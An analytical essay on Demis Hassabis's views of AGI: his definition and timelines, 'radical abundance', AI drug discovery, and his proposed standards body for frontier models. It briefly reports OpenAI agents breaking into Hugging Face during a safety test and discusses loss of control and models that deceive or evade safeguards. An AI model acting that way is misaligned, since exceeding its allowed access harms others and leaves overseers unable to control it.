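# Demis Hassabis on AGI: the promise of "radical abundance" and the warning that society is not ready

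## Who is Demis Hassabis, what does he mean by AGI, and when does he expect it?

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who co-founded the company DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He has spent most of his career working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He says AGI could end disease and open an era of "radical abundance", in which energy and resources are so cheap that scarcity no longer meaningfully constrains people. He also says society is not ready for AGI.

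### Career

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video game developer, then a neuroscientist with a doctorate on memory and imagination. In 2010 he pitched DeepMind to British venture capitalists with a two-step business plan. He recalled it in a talk at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026): "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He meant to build AGI and then apply it, above all, to the big questions in science and medicine.

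Google bought DeepMind in 2014 after giving Hassabis a pledge against military use. That pledge no longer stands, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Hassabis's team immediately turned to biology. They built AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and won him his share of the Nobel Prize. He also founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company under Google's parent, Alphabet, to build on AlphaFold.

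On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). The new position may let him speak more freely. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the Gemini models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the next flagship Gemini was months late at the time and that several senior researchers had left. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic.

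### What he counts as AGI

Hassabis gives his fullest account of what he means by AGI in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview with a Google colleague (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He defines it there as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He uses the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. He also chooses it because he regards the brain as a rough biological version of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. In principle, the brain could therefore learn anything computable. Real systems have limited time and memory and must specialise to some degree, so he requires AGI only to match everything human brains are known to have done, not to be the best possible system at every task.

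That is a higher bar than it may sound, because no single person has every capability that people have shown. A machine that matched a competent adult at every desk job would still fall short if it could not also do what the greatest scientists and artists did.

Hassabis thought current systems fell short in two main ways, consistency and invention. A model could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students, and then make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone worded the question slightly differently, which a human mathematician would not do. He has used invention as a benchmark for years. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he asked whether AI, which can play Go at the level of a world champion, could have invented the game.

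His best-known test, which applies the same idea to physics, is whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1910 could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he told Manyika.

The test's one real strength is that the examiners already know the right answer, whereas physicists might need years to judge a new theory proposed today. But the test would be hard to run well. The surviving text from before 1910 is a small fraction of what a modern model learns from, so a failure might reflect thin data rather than a lack of creativity. If the system succeeded, its builders, who know the answer, might have nudged it there. The test also sets a very high standard, since nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed it.

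For Hassabis, passing the Einstein test, or something like it, is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. He told Manyika that he would want to see several clear cases of invention, such as new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians agree is deeply meaningful, before he would consider a system even a candidate. He would then want an exhaustive search for gaps in its abilities.

### Why his dates are hard to compare with other people's

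Many people in the industry use the term differently. In the *TIME* interview of April 2025, Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that technologists mean a system that can do economically valuable labour better or cheaper than a human, whereas Hassabis was describing a scientist. Hassabis liked the distinction. He complained of "a lot of watering down" of the definition and said one motive might be fundraising.

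In that interview, Hassabis estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. The subject had come up because two rivals had just given much shorter timelines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI within Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it could come as early as 2026.

Hassabis's later date does not by itself show that he expected slower progress than Altman and Amodei, because the three may define AGI differently. Two forecasters could agree exactly on what machines will be able to do in each coming year and still give dates years apart, if one counts a machine as AGI when it can do most office work for less than a human salary and the other only when it could have produced general relativity. Perrigo's interview gives Altman's and Amodei's dates without their definitions, so it does not provide enough information to compare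 their forecasts properly with Hassabis's.

If a system that meets his standard arrives in 2030, systems that can do a great deal of paid work should arrive earlier, so disruption should begin before his date. He seems to agree, since he told Perrigo that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would have some effect on jobs before AGI. A good deal of valuable work is physical, and a machine could rediscover relativity without being able to fix a boiler, but for desk work this order seems fairly safe to assume.

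Press reports often attach Hassabis's date for AGI to a looser definition than his. Fortune (2025) described AGI as algorithms "just as smart as humans". Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* described it as AI that can perform "a range of intellectual tasks" at or beyond human level.

### His forecasts, in order

Hassabis prefers to talk about a probability distribution rather than a single year, and his wording varies with the occasion. The table lists his main public statements from January 2025 to July 2026. They include remarks to Axios in May 2026, reported in *DeepMind CEO*, and a line from his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The third column is calculated from the date of each statement.

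| Date | What he said | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| April 2025 | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | 2030–2035 | Perrigo |
| June 2025 | "dead on track" to possibly build it in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Fortune, from an interview with *WIRED* |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | McDowell; Business Chief |
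| May 2026 | Broadly around 2030, with 2029 now possible | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| July 2026 | "only a few short years away" | None given | Hassabis |

In the July essay, Hassabis gives his definition of AGI and his forecast in the same sentence, so the forecast clearly uses his strict standard. He repeated both in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), published the same day as the essay, 14 July.

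Hassabis's estimate lengthened between January and April 2025, by two years at the near end and five at the far end, then steadily shortened from as much as ten years to a few. He did not tell Perrigo why the April estimate was longer, and there was probably no particular reason. The estimates are round numbers given in conversation, and when he gave the April one he also told Perrigo that he would not be surprised by a shorter wait.

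The year 2030 falls inside or at the edge of every range in the table. The main change was in the latest date Hassabis allowed for, which moved from 2035 in the spring of 2025 to 2031 a year later. So he became more confident about roughly the same date, and most of the apparent shortening in "years away" is due to time passing.

Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that he had become more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, citing agents as a reason. "We can see agents really happening now", he said. At Stanford that month, he said that several developments were coming together sooner than he had expected, and that agents and their use of software tools had become useful in people's daily work that year.

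Hassabis's timeline fits awkwardly with his own list of what AI still lacks. In January 2025 he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to form hypotheses. In the conversation with Manyika he said it was an open question whether building larger versions of current models would be enough. He would not be surprised if AGI still needed a small number of breakthroughs as large as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) or deep reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error method that DeepMind first used on Atari games). Deep reinforcement learning dates from about 2013 and the transformer from about 2017. If the field needs two more breakthroughs of that size by 2030, researchers will have to find them at least as quickly as they did then, and they can't schedule discoveries when they don't yet know what those discoveries are.

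Some evidence makes Hassabis's 2030 estimate more than a guess, though it doesn't establish a date. AI research has far more money and people than it had in 2013, and its tools now speed up the researchers' work. He also has a good record of judging what is feasible. By his account, when DeepMind took on protein structure prediction, most people thought a solution was at least ten or twenty years away. Where he admits misjudging the technology, he was too cautious. He told the Stanford audience that the success of transformers at language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years.

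Hassabis suspects that other people's timelines serve their fundraising, but a similar suspicion could apply to him, since he ran a laboratory in the same race until August 2026. He has also admitted to choosing words for effect. At Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning at the start of a new era that AGI would bring about. He wanted governments and economists to hurry, and he told Axios that the terms were "a little bit provocative". That is a reason to discount the phrase, but a weaker reason to discount his date for AGI, because 2030 was already within his range in early 2025, before he was using such language.

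As of December 2026, none of the forecasts in the table can be judged right or wrong, because the earliest year any of them implies is 2028.

### Two nearer predictions

Hassabis also made two shorter-range predictions to Perrigo in April 2025. In the first, he said he was "pretty sure" that AI systems would soon be able to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. He did not say what "soon" meant, so there is no date by which the prediction could be judged wrong.

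By Hassabis's own standard, solving one of the seven prize problems does not amount to AGI. He made the prediction to contrast it with a harder task, which he told Perrigo would be coming up with a set of equally interesting conjectures. He told Manyika that no AI system could yet have posed the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Solving such a problem is therefore evidence of how fast AI is improving at problem-solving, but his forecast for AGI also requires invention, which may not improve on the same schedule.

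The second prediction was that coding assistants, already "getting pretty good", would be very good by the following year. In May 2026 he told Axios that coding agents were making engineers "much more productive". This supports the prediction, although it is his own assessment and his company sells such tools.

Hassabis made the coding prediction while answering a broader question about when AI could contribute to AI research as an automated researcher. In 2025 he said this was "a few years away" because AI assistants still could not design the structure of an operating system as well as the best programmers. A year later he described "soft self-improvement", in which AI tools speed up the engineers who build the next tools, but people remain involved. He said all the leading laboratories were working on systems that could do more of this work themselves, and he expected clear gains in the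 speed of research along with new risks. If those gains are large, AGI could arrive before 2030.

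## What does he mean by "radical abundance" and the end of disease, and does the reasoning hold?

Hassabis expects AGI to do the most good by solving what he calls root-node problems, whose solutions would unlock many others. He gave *WIRED* these examples in June 2025: curing terrible diseases, making lives longer and healthier, and finding new energy sources (quoted in Burleigh, 2025, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*). He bases his case for radical abundance on energy.

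### The abundance argument

In his *TIME* interview with Perrigo, Hassabis argued that energy would cost "basically zero" if AI helped to solve fusion (energy from joining atomic nuclei, as the sun does), optimal batteries and superconductors (materials that carry current without loss). Desalination plants could then end water shortages, since they need "just energy and sea water". The same energy could split sea water into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap fuel would help open up space, and people could mine asteroids, although he said the infrastructure would take decades to build.

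By then, he argued, one person could have more resources without another having less. He thinks that would remove a major source of conflict and inequality, though not the only one.

Before Hassabis made this argument, the engineer Eric Drexler used the phrase "radical abundance" as the title of a 2013 book about cheap manufacturing with molecular machinery.

Hassabis's dates are hard to reconcile. He told *WIRED* that an era in which humans "colonize the galaxy" would begin in 2030, which leaves little time for infrastructure he expects to take decades. *Fortune* (2026) put his timeline at 15 years. Perhaps "begin" refers only to the first steps.

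Nobody knows whether AI will solve fusion, but even if it does, energy will be nearly free only if the equipment to produce and deliver it costs almost nothing to build. Solar power has no fuel cost and still isn't free, because somebody has to pay for the panels, the land, the grid connection and the interest on the loans. A fusion reactor would also run on cheap fuel, but it would be a far more complicated machine than a solar panel. Better batteries would let solar farms supply power at night, and superconductors would cut losses on the grid, but people would have to build those too.

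AGI might achieve that by running robots that make and install power plants with very little human labour. This seems the most natural way to repair the argument, but Hassabis did not offer it to Perrigo. It would also make abundance depend on a huge programme of robotics and construction as well as scientific discovery.

### What free energy would do to the price of water

Desalination shows how much difference this makes. The most efficient common method is reverse osmosis, which pumps sea water through a membrane that holds back the salt. A comparison by the Energy for Growth Hub lists its electricity use as 5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of water and its average cost as $0.98 to $1.82. The data scientist Ritchie, in *How much energy does desalinisation use?*, estimated that desalinating the 1,135 litres of water an average American household uses each day would take 1,450 kilowatt-hours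 a year. That works out at about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre.

Energy makes up between a third and a little over half of the cost of desalinated water, according to Energy Monitor's *Is Desalination Expensive*. If energy were free, the price would fall from $1.40 per cubic metre, the middle of the cost range above, to about 93 cents if energy's share is a third, or 70 cents if it is half. Ritchie's American household would pay roughly $290 to $390 a year instead of $580, before the cost of delivery.

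The smaller saving is probably more accurate. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a cubic metre costs 35 to 50 cents, or between a quarter and just over a third of $1.40.

The rest of the price pays for the plant, membranes, staff and financing. The World Bank's *The Role of Desalination in an Increasingly Water-Scarce World* (2019) also covers how location, plant size, the quality of the incoming water and environmental rules affect the price. Plants also have to dispose of brine, which harms marine life if untreated.

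Free energy would still help, partly by making it cheaper to treat brine and pump water inland. But the Energy for Growth Hub counts more than 18,000 desalination plants already running in more than 150 countries, so many places that have a coast and can afford the technology already use it. Many people without safe water live far from the sea, or in places that cannot pay for pipes and treatment plants. Cheap electricity alone would not make what Hassabis called "all water access problems" go away.

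Rocket fuel is an even weaker example, because propellant is a very small part of the cost of a launch. Most of the money goes into building and operating the rocket.

The idea of a root node may partly explain the optimism. In computer science tree diagrams, each node has only one parent, so everything below the root depends on it through a single path. But water shortage has several causes, including energy, construction costs, geography and bad government, and solving one leaves the others in place.

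### Who would get the gains

Perrigo objected that even with cheap energy, some people will own the wealth and others will not. Land is finite, and somebody will get rich from the asteroids. He suggested to Hassabis that sharing the gains would take "a major political revolution". The sociologist James Hughes similarly objects that abundance will involve a struggle over who gets the new goods.

Hunger is a good reason to take this seriously. Farmers already grow enough to feed everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry, mostly because they are poor or live in war zones.

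Hassabis replied that he was imagining a world that is no longer zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective". He said that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with that. He also said he had not spent much of his own time on how the wealth would reach everyone, "although probably I increasingly should", and that top economists should be thinking about it.

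His argument is stronger on poverty than on inequality. If water, heat and transport become much cheaper, poor people can be far better off even if the gap between them and the technology's owners widens. But lower prices depend on competition. If only one company had a working fusion design, it could charge slightly less for electricity than its rivals and keep the rest as profit. Its customers would then save little, even though energy had become almost free to produce.

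Hassabis also exaggerates how zero-sum the world is now. He told Perrigo that when resources are limited, "things ultimately become zero-sum". But both sides of a trade usually gain, and the world has become many times richer over the past two centuries even though its resources are limited. Some things, though, would stay scarce no matter how much energy there was, such as a particular house by the sea or the presidency, and people with plenty of everything else might compete harder for them.

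In the *WIRED* interview, he said that society must also shift to a non-zero-sum mindset. This is a large additional condition. Cheap resources would not be enough, because people would also have to stop seeing one another's gains as their own losses, which rich people today do not reliably do.

His view of climate policy makes this harder to believe. He told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough, which is one reason he compares AI to the cavalry. But sharing the gains from AGI would also take collective action. He could answer that cutting emissions requires sacrifice, while sharing a surplus only requires people to accept a smaller gain. That difference is real, but it may not last once the owners of the new wealth come to think of it as theirs.

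### The claim about disease

Hassabis made his claim about disease in two interviews published in April 2025. On *60 Minutes* he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He told Perrigo that "10-plus years from now" AI could be "potentially curing maybe all diseases".

The second version is much more cautious. It contains both "potentially" and "maybe", and "10-plus years" sets no deadline, whereas the *60 Minutes* version points to about 2035. Even in that version, "within reach" could mean that scientists will know how to make the cures by then, not that patients will have them. Business Today's headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), used the shorter time frame.

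Taken literally, an end to disease would also require every cure to reach everyone who needs it. Drugs have been able to cure tuberculosis since the mid-twentieth century, but it still kills more than a million people a year.

On *60 Minutes*, Hassabis supported the claim by saying that it takes on average "10 years and billions of dollars to design just one drug", and that AI could perhaps cut this to months or even weeks. But ten years is roughly how long the whole process takes, including tests in people. Design is only the early part, so even if AI made it almost instant, the years that follow would remain.

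### What AlphaFold does and what it leaves undone

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and where a drug can attach. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence alone, and CBS News reported that DeepMind used it to predict 200 million structures in one year.

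AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, the class that includes most pills. Isomorphic has since added its own system, IsoDDE, which MoveTheNeedle.news describes in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). IsoDDE estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, which helps chemists decide which molecules are worth making. It can also find binding sites that are hidden when a protein is examined on its own.

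In the company's tests on structures least like those in the training data, IsoDDE placed a small molecule correctly only about half the time, though this was a big improvement on AlphaFold 3, which did so about a quarter of the time. The gap was smaller on familiar structures.

To work as a medicine, a molecule that binds well to its target must reach the right tissue, stay there long enough and leave the rest of the body unharmed. Blocking the target also has to help the patient, and researchers often work for years before learning that it doesn't.

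The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe wrote in *Chemistry World* in 2022 that finding a protein's structure rarely holds up a drug project, and that most drugs fail in trials because researchers chose the wrong target or because the drug did something unexpected in the body.

Protein folding was also unusually well suited to AI. Experimenters had spent decades building a public archive of measured structures, so DeepMind had examples to train on and right answers to check against. There is no comparable archive of what thousands of new molecules do inside human bodies over several years, and building one would require clinical trials.

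### How long trials take and how often drugs fail

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the three phases of human testing.

| Phase | People | What researchers test | Length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether it seems to work, and side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
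| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Whether it beats the alternative, and safety at scale | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the three rates shows that only 6 to 7% of the drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. If "several months" means about half a year, the phases take 2 to 6.5 years in total, not counting gaps between them or the FDA's review.

Better molecules should help most in Phase 1, where drugs often fail because they are unsafe, and there is some evidence that they do. The blogger Dubach cites an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1. In Phase 2, where researchers begin to learn whether the drug treats the disease, about 40% passed, which is close to the usual rate, though the sample was small. Even if every drug passed Phase 1, only 8 to 10% would get through the later phases at the FDA's rates.

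As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

### Isomorphic Labs' record

Hassabis has tried to turn AlphaFold into medicines through Isomorphic, which has not yet announced a human trial. In 2025 he said it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

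Quartz (2026) reported in May that he had told Bloomberg he "misspoke" about the first deadline and had meant preclinical trials, which come before any tests in people. That is possible, since the terms are easy to mix up in conversation, but the company was openly discussing human trials at the time. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's description of its own drug development, which included the words "put them into human clinical trials".

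On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic announced that it had raised another $5 billion, bringing its total to $7.7 billion. Hassabis would not give an updated target for the first trials, but he said that regulatory submissions were on track and that the company would have more to announce in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). Isomorphic has not said which drug it will test first.

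Drug companies often miss dates by a year, so the delay alone is weak evidence against Hassabis's larger claim. The length of clinical trials is a bigger problem. If the first trial starts in early 2027 and goes well, the drug would finish Phase 3 between 2029 and mid-2033. That would be only one drug, and the decade he mentioned on *60 Minutes* ends in 2035.

He told Bloomberg that Isomorphic was building a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year". If 300 a year entered trials and passed at the usual rates, about 20 would succeed, but there are thousands of diseases.

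Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, is much more hopeful. In the Isomorphic Labs (2026) funding announcement, he said its teams were "routinely solving complex biological problems" that had held up traditional research for decades. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the announcement reported positive preclinical results without publishing the data. Novartis's decision to expand its work with Isomorphic is somewhat better evidence. Dubach notes that Novartis doubled its programmes with the company to six in February 2025, presumably because its scientists liked what they had seen.

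Hassabis's best defence is that Isomorphic works with today's tools, whereas he expects AGI around 2030. A system that could work out what causes a disease might choose much better targets, which would raise the pass rates in Phases 2 and 3, where most failures occur. If both rates rose to 70%, about a third of drugs would pass all three phases, roughly five times as many as now.

AGI would have more trouble shortening the trials. Researchers testing whether a drug prevents dementia have to wait to see who gets the disease, however well the drug was designed. Simulations or early warning signs in the blood might eventually replace some of that waiting, but regulators would first need evidence that these methods predict what happens to patients. If AGI arrives in 2030, all of this would have to happen in about five years to meet the *60 Minutes* date, which looks very unlikely. The looser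 version he gave Perrigo is harder to rule out, mainly because it has no deadline.

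## What does he say society is not ready for, and why does he build AGI anyway?

In the *TIME* interview where Hassabis described radical abundance, Perrigo asked what keeps him up at night. Hassabis answered that AGI was coming very soon and that "I'm not sure society's quite ready for that yet". Over the following year he named at least five things that were not ready: methods for controlling AI, ways to keep it from people who would misuse it, international rules, institutions for sharing the gains, and ideas about how people should live and govern themselves once machines can do their work.

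### What is not ready

His two main fears are loss of control and misuse. In April 2025 he asked how people could "stay in charge of those systems" as they become more autonomous and start to improve themselves. Safeguards would have to work against a system clever enough to look for ways around them. He told Perrigo that nobody can yet quantify this risk, since eminent researchers disagree about it, and that the right answer was "somewhere in the middle". Their disagreement is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't make a middle position more likely to be right.

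By January 2026 he sounded more confident, calling technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space" in a Davos session that the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. It is hard to see how he could know that about a risk nobody can measure. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, during a safety test later that year.

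Misuse is a problem because an AI that searches for cures could also search for toxins. "How do you stop bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends?" Hassabis asked at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. Open models make misuse harder to stop because anyone can download their files and nobody can recall them. In July 2026 he told Axios that open models could contain dangerous cyber capabilities, and worse biological and nuclear threats, within 18 months.

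He also sees the good side of that spread. At Stanford in May 2026, according to McDowell's transcript, he called it amazing that everyone can use something close to the best AI only a few months after the leading laboratories have it. That is a great opportunity for a student in India, but it also means hospitals and power companies have only those few months to fix their defences before attackers get the same tools.

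In Paris, Hassabis said that rules for AI "had to be international", or nations would compete. He was not hopeful, telling Axios, "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," and adding, "Just look at climate." The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI, which critics already thought too weak.

He expressed his doubts about sharing the new wealth fairly most clearly at Davos, where he said, "I don't know if we have the right institutions to do that". Until AGI arrives, he expects a fairly normal disruption, in which some junior jobs and internships disappear and better jobs replace them. After that, he said, we would be in "uncharted territory". In May 2026 he complained to Axios that his economist friends were "still not taking this seriously enough".

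Hassabis told the Stanford audience that economists ask him where AI shows up in GDP, which is a fair question. At Davos the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said the studies she had seen did not find any clear effect on employment. But governments plan for pandemics before anyone falls ill, and if there is a decent chance that Hassabis is right about 2030, waiting for the data would leave very little time to prepare. Some economists have already started, including Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who for several years has been modelling what AGI could do to wages.

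The last kind of unreadiness is political and philosophical. Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that citizens won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. Hassabis replied that democracy has problems too and "maybe there's something better". He thought people would need "a new philosophy of how to live".

That reply doesn't address the worry. If ordinary people lose their bargaining power, a better political philosophy won't help them much, because they will have no way to make anyone adopt it. Oil states are probably the closest test we have, because their governments can live on oil money and need little from their citizens. Many are autocracies, although Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has stayed one.

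At Davos he suggested that meaning and purpose might be harder to sort out than the economics. This seems doubtful, since plenty of retired people live well without a job, and he himself gave good examples of things people do for reasons other than money, from art to extreme sports. Societies have much less experience of keeping a government accountable to people whose work it doesn't need.

### The cavalry

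Hassabis builds AGI anyway because he thinks the world is already in trouble and needs AI's help. He told Perrigo that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was on its way. He compared AI to the cavalry coming to the rescue.

Climate is his main example. He does not expect countries to act together in time, so he looks to inventions that would make clean energy attractive without a treaty. In January 2026 he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that new technology was "one of the only ways to tackle climate in today's fragmented political world".

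Solar power partly supports this argument. Solar panels became so cheap that countries with little interest in climate policy now install them in huge numbers, which reduces the need for collective action. But they became cheap partly because of a good deal of earlier political action: governments, above all Germany's and China's, spent years subsidising them.

The bigger weakness in this argument is that help need not come from AGI. At Stanford, Hassabis said that if he could have "waved a magic wand", the best researchers would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, checking each step. AGI would have come perhaps ten years later, but in the meantime they would have turned parts of the work into specialised systems, "more AlphaFolds", and used those to cure diseases. He said "we wouldn't need to wait" for AGI to get the benefits.

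If so, the urgency of disease and climate change is a much stronger reason to build specialised tools quickly than to hurry toward AGI. He could reply that some problems need a general system. His hope of ending all disease does seem to depend on one, and in that case a ten-year delay would mean many more deaths. How many depends on how much of the benefit specialised tools could deliver, which nobody knows.

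### Wanting more time while running in the race

Hassabis says he would like AI development to go more slowly. Speaking to Albergotti about shortages of memory chips, he said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". At Davos he said a slightly slower pace would help society get this right, "but that would require some coordination".

Hassabis doubts that the world can coordinate, and this doubt has conflicting implications. It is why he wants powerful AI soon to address climate change, but it also means that companies and countries will build AI in a rush, with less testing than it needs. In Paris, he cited climate as a reason to doubt that nations would agree on AI.

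He says he keeps building AGI because the laboratories are in a prisoners' dilemma. All of them would be better off if everyone took time to test, but each one gains by releasing sooner, whatever the others do. A company that stops to be careful loses customers while its rivals continue. The United States and China are also racing each other. He told the Stanford audience that Google DeepMind is "an important actor, but we're only one actor".

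When Hassabis said at Davos that more time would be better for the world, Minton Beddoes answered, "Well, you guys could do something about that", and closed the session. A few minutes earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that his company couldn't slow down while China was building the same technology, but that if the US stopped selling China chips, he and Hassabis could work out the rest between them.

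The criticism has force because Google is helping to drive the race. Earlier in the same session, Hassabis described with some pride how he had restored the "startup mentality" and how his teams were shipping models "more and more quickly" into Google's products. He can do that and still sincerely wish for a slower race. But a prisoners' dilemma excuses a company only if it can't change the incentives, and Google, one of the richest companies in the world, can at least publicly offer to slow down if its rivals do the same.

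That offer would mean more now than it did in January. On 12 September 2026 Amodei said the industry must slow down. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, called Amodei's proposal to slow releases "worth considering", according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Eleven days after Amodei spoke, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Amodei's and Altman's statements don't bind their companies, and China remains a real obstacle. But with Google's two main American rivals both publicly in favour of slowing down, "anyone who slows down alone will lose" explains less of why Hassabis builds AGI anyway.

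Hassabis might also say that if he left, the race to build AGI would continue with one fewer worried person among its leaders. That may well be true, but every worried leader of an AI company can say the same. The best test of this argument is how he uses his influence, and his most substantial attempt to use it so far is the plan he published in July 2026.

### The standards body he proposed

The plan came after a confused month in Washington. In June the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules on 17 June. Hassabis told Axios that the freeze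 had been "a bit of a wake-up call".

In his essay of 14 July, Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. In Hassabis's version, AI companies would provide most of the money, enough to hire first-rate scientists and run large tests. He told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority on the board.

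The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model scoring above the threshold would count as a frontier model, whether open or closed and whichever country it came from. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body would update its tests often, perhaps every three months at first.

Companies would then volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The companies would help design the tests at first, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

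Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

The July plan fits what he had said about regulation at Stanford two months earlier. He thought ordinary rules were too slow for AI, and that a rule written two years before would "almost certainly" be the wrong one by then. So the plan leaves the details to a body that can change its tests quickly, and makes nothing compulsory until the tests work. That is a sensible way to regulate something people don't yet understand well, but it leaves the companies free to ignore the body during the years when, by his own forecast, AGI may arrive.

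Some of the details are weak. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over its model the day before launch and still comply. The essay doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what would trigger one, or what would happen to a lab that refused.

The plan also checks models mainly just before they go on sale. A system that improves itself could become dangerous earlier, while its makers are still using it privately. Only the slowdown clause, the vaguest part of the plan, deals with that risk. Closing the US market also wouldn't do much about open models, since an attacker can download one published abroad whether or not it has passed an American test.

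### Support, criticism and what happened next

Other industry leaders praised the idea, including Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and even Elon Musk, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Martin Peers of the technology news site The Information listed several more admirers but added that "those accolades won't get us far".

Despite the praise, Amodei and Altman disagreed. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a dangerous model from the first day. Altman preferred an international forum that would certify countries and companies, modeled on the UN's nuclear watchdog. The clear advantage of Amodei's version is that a careless company could not opt out. The drawback, which Hassabis worries about, is that officials might lock in the wrong rules.

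Critics told Axios they feared regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulator for its own benefit. The big laboratories have the lawyers and security staff to handle a complicated review, but a start-up close to the threshold might not. Industry funding adds to the worry, and a fixed compulsory fee would be safer than voluntary contributions because a company could not threaten to withdraw it after a bad result.

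Hassabis insisted in Paris that rules had to be international, so starting in one country is also a retreat. He presents the American body as a first step toward shared standards, which may be the only realistic order. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead. But a Chinese laboratory that doesn't need American customers would have little reason to submit to the American body.

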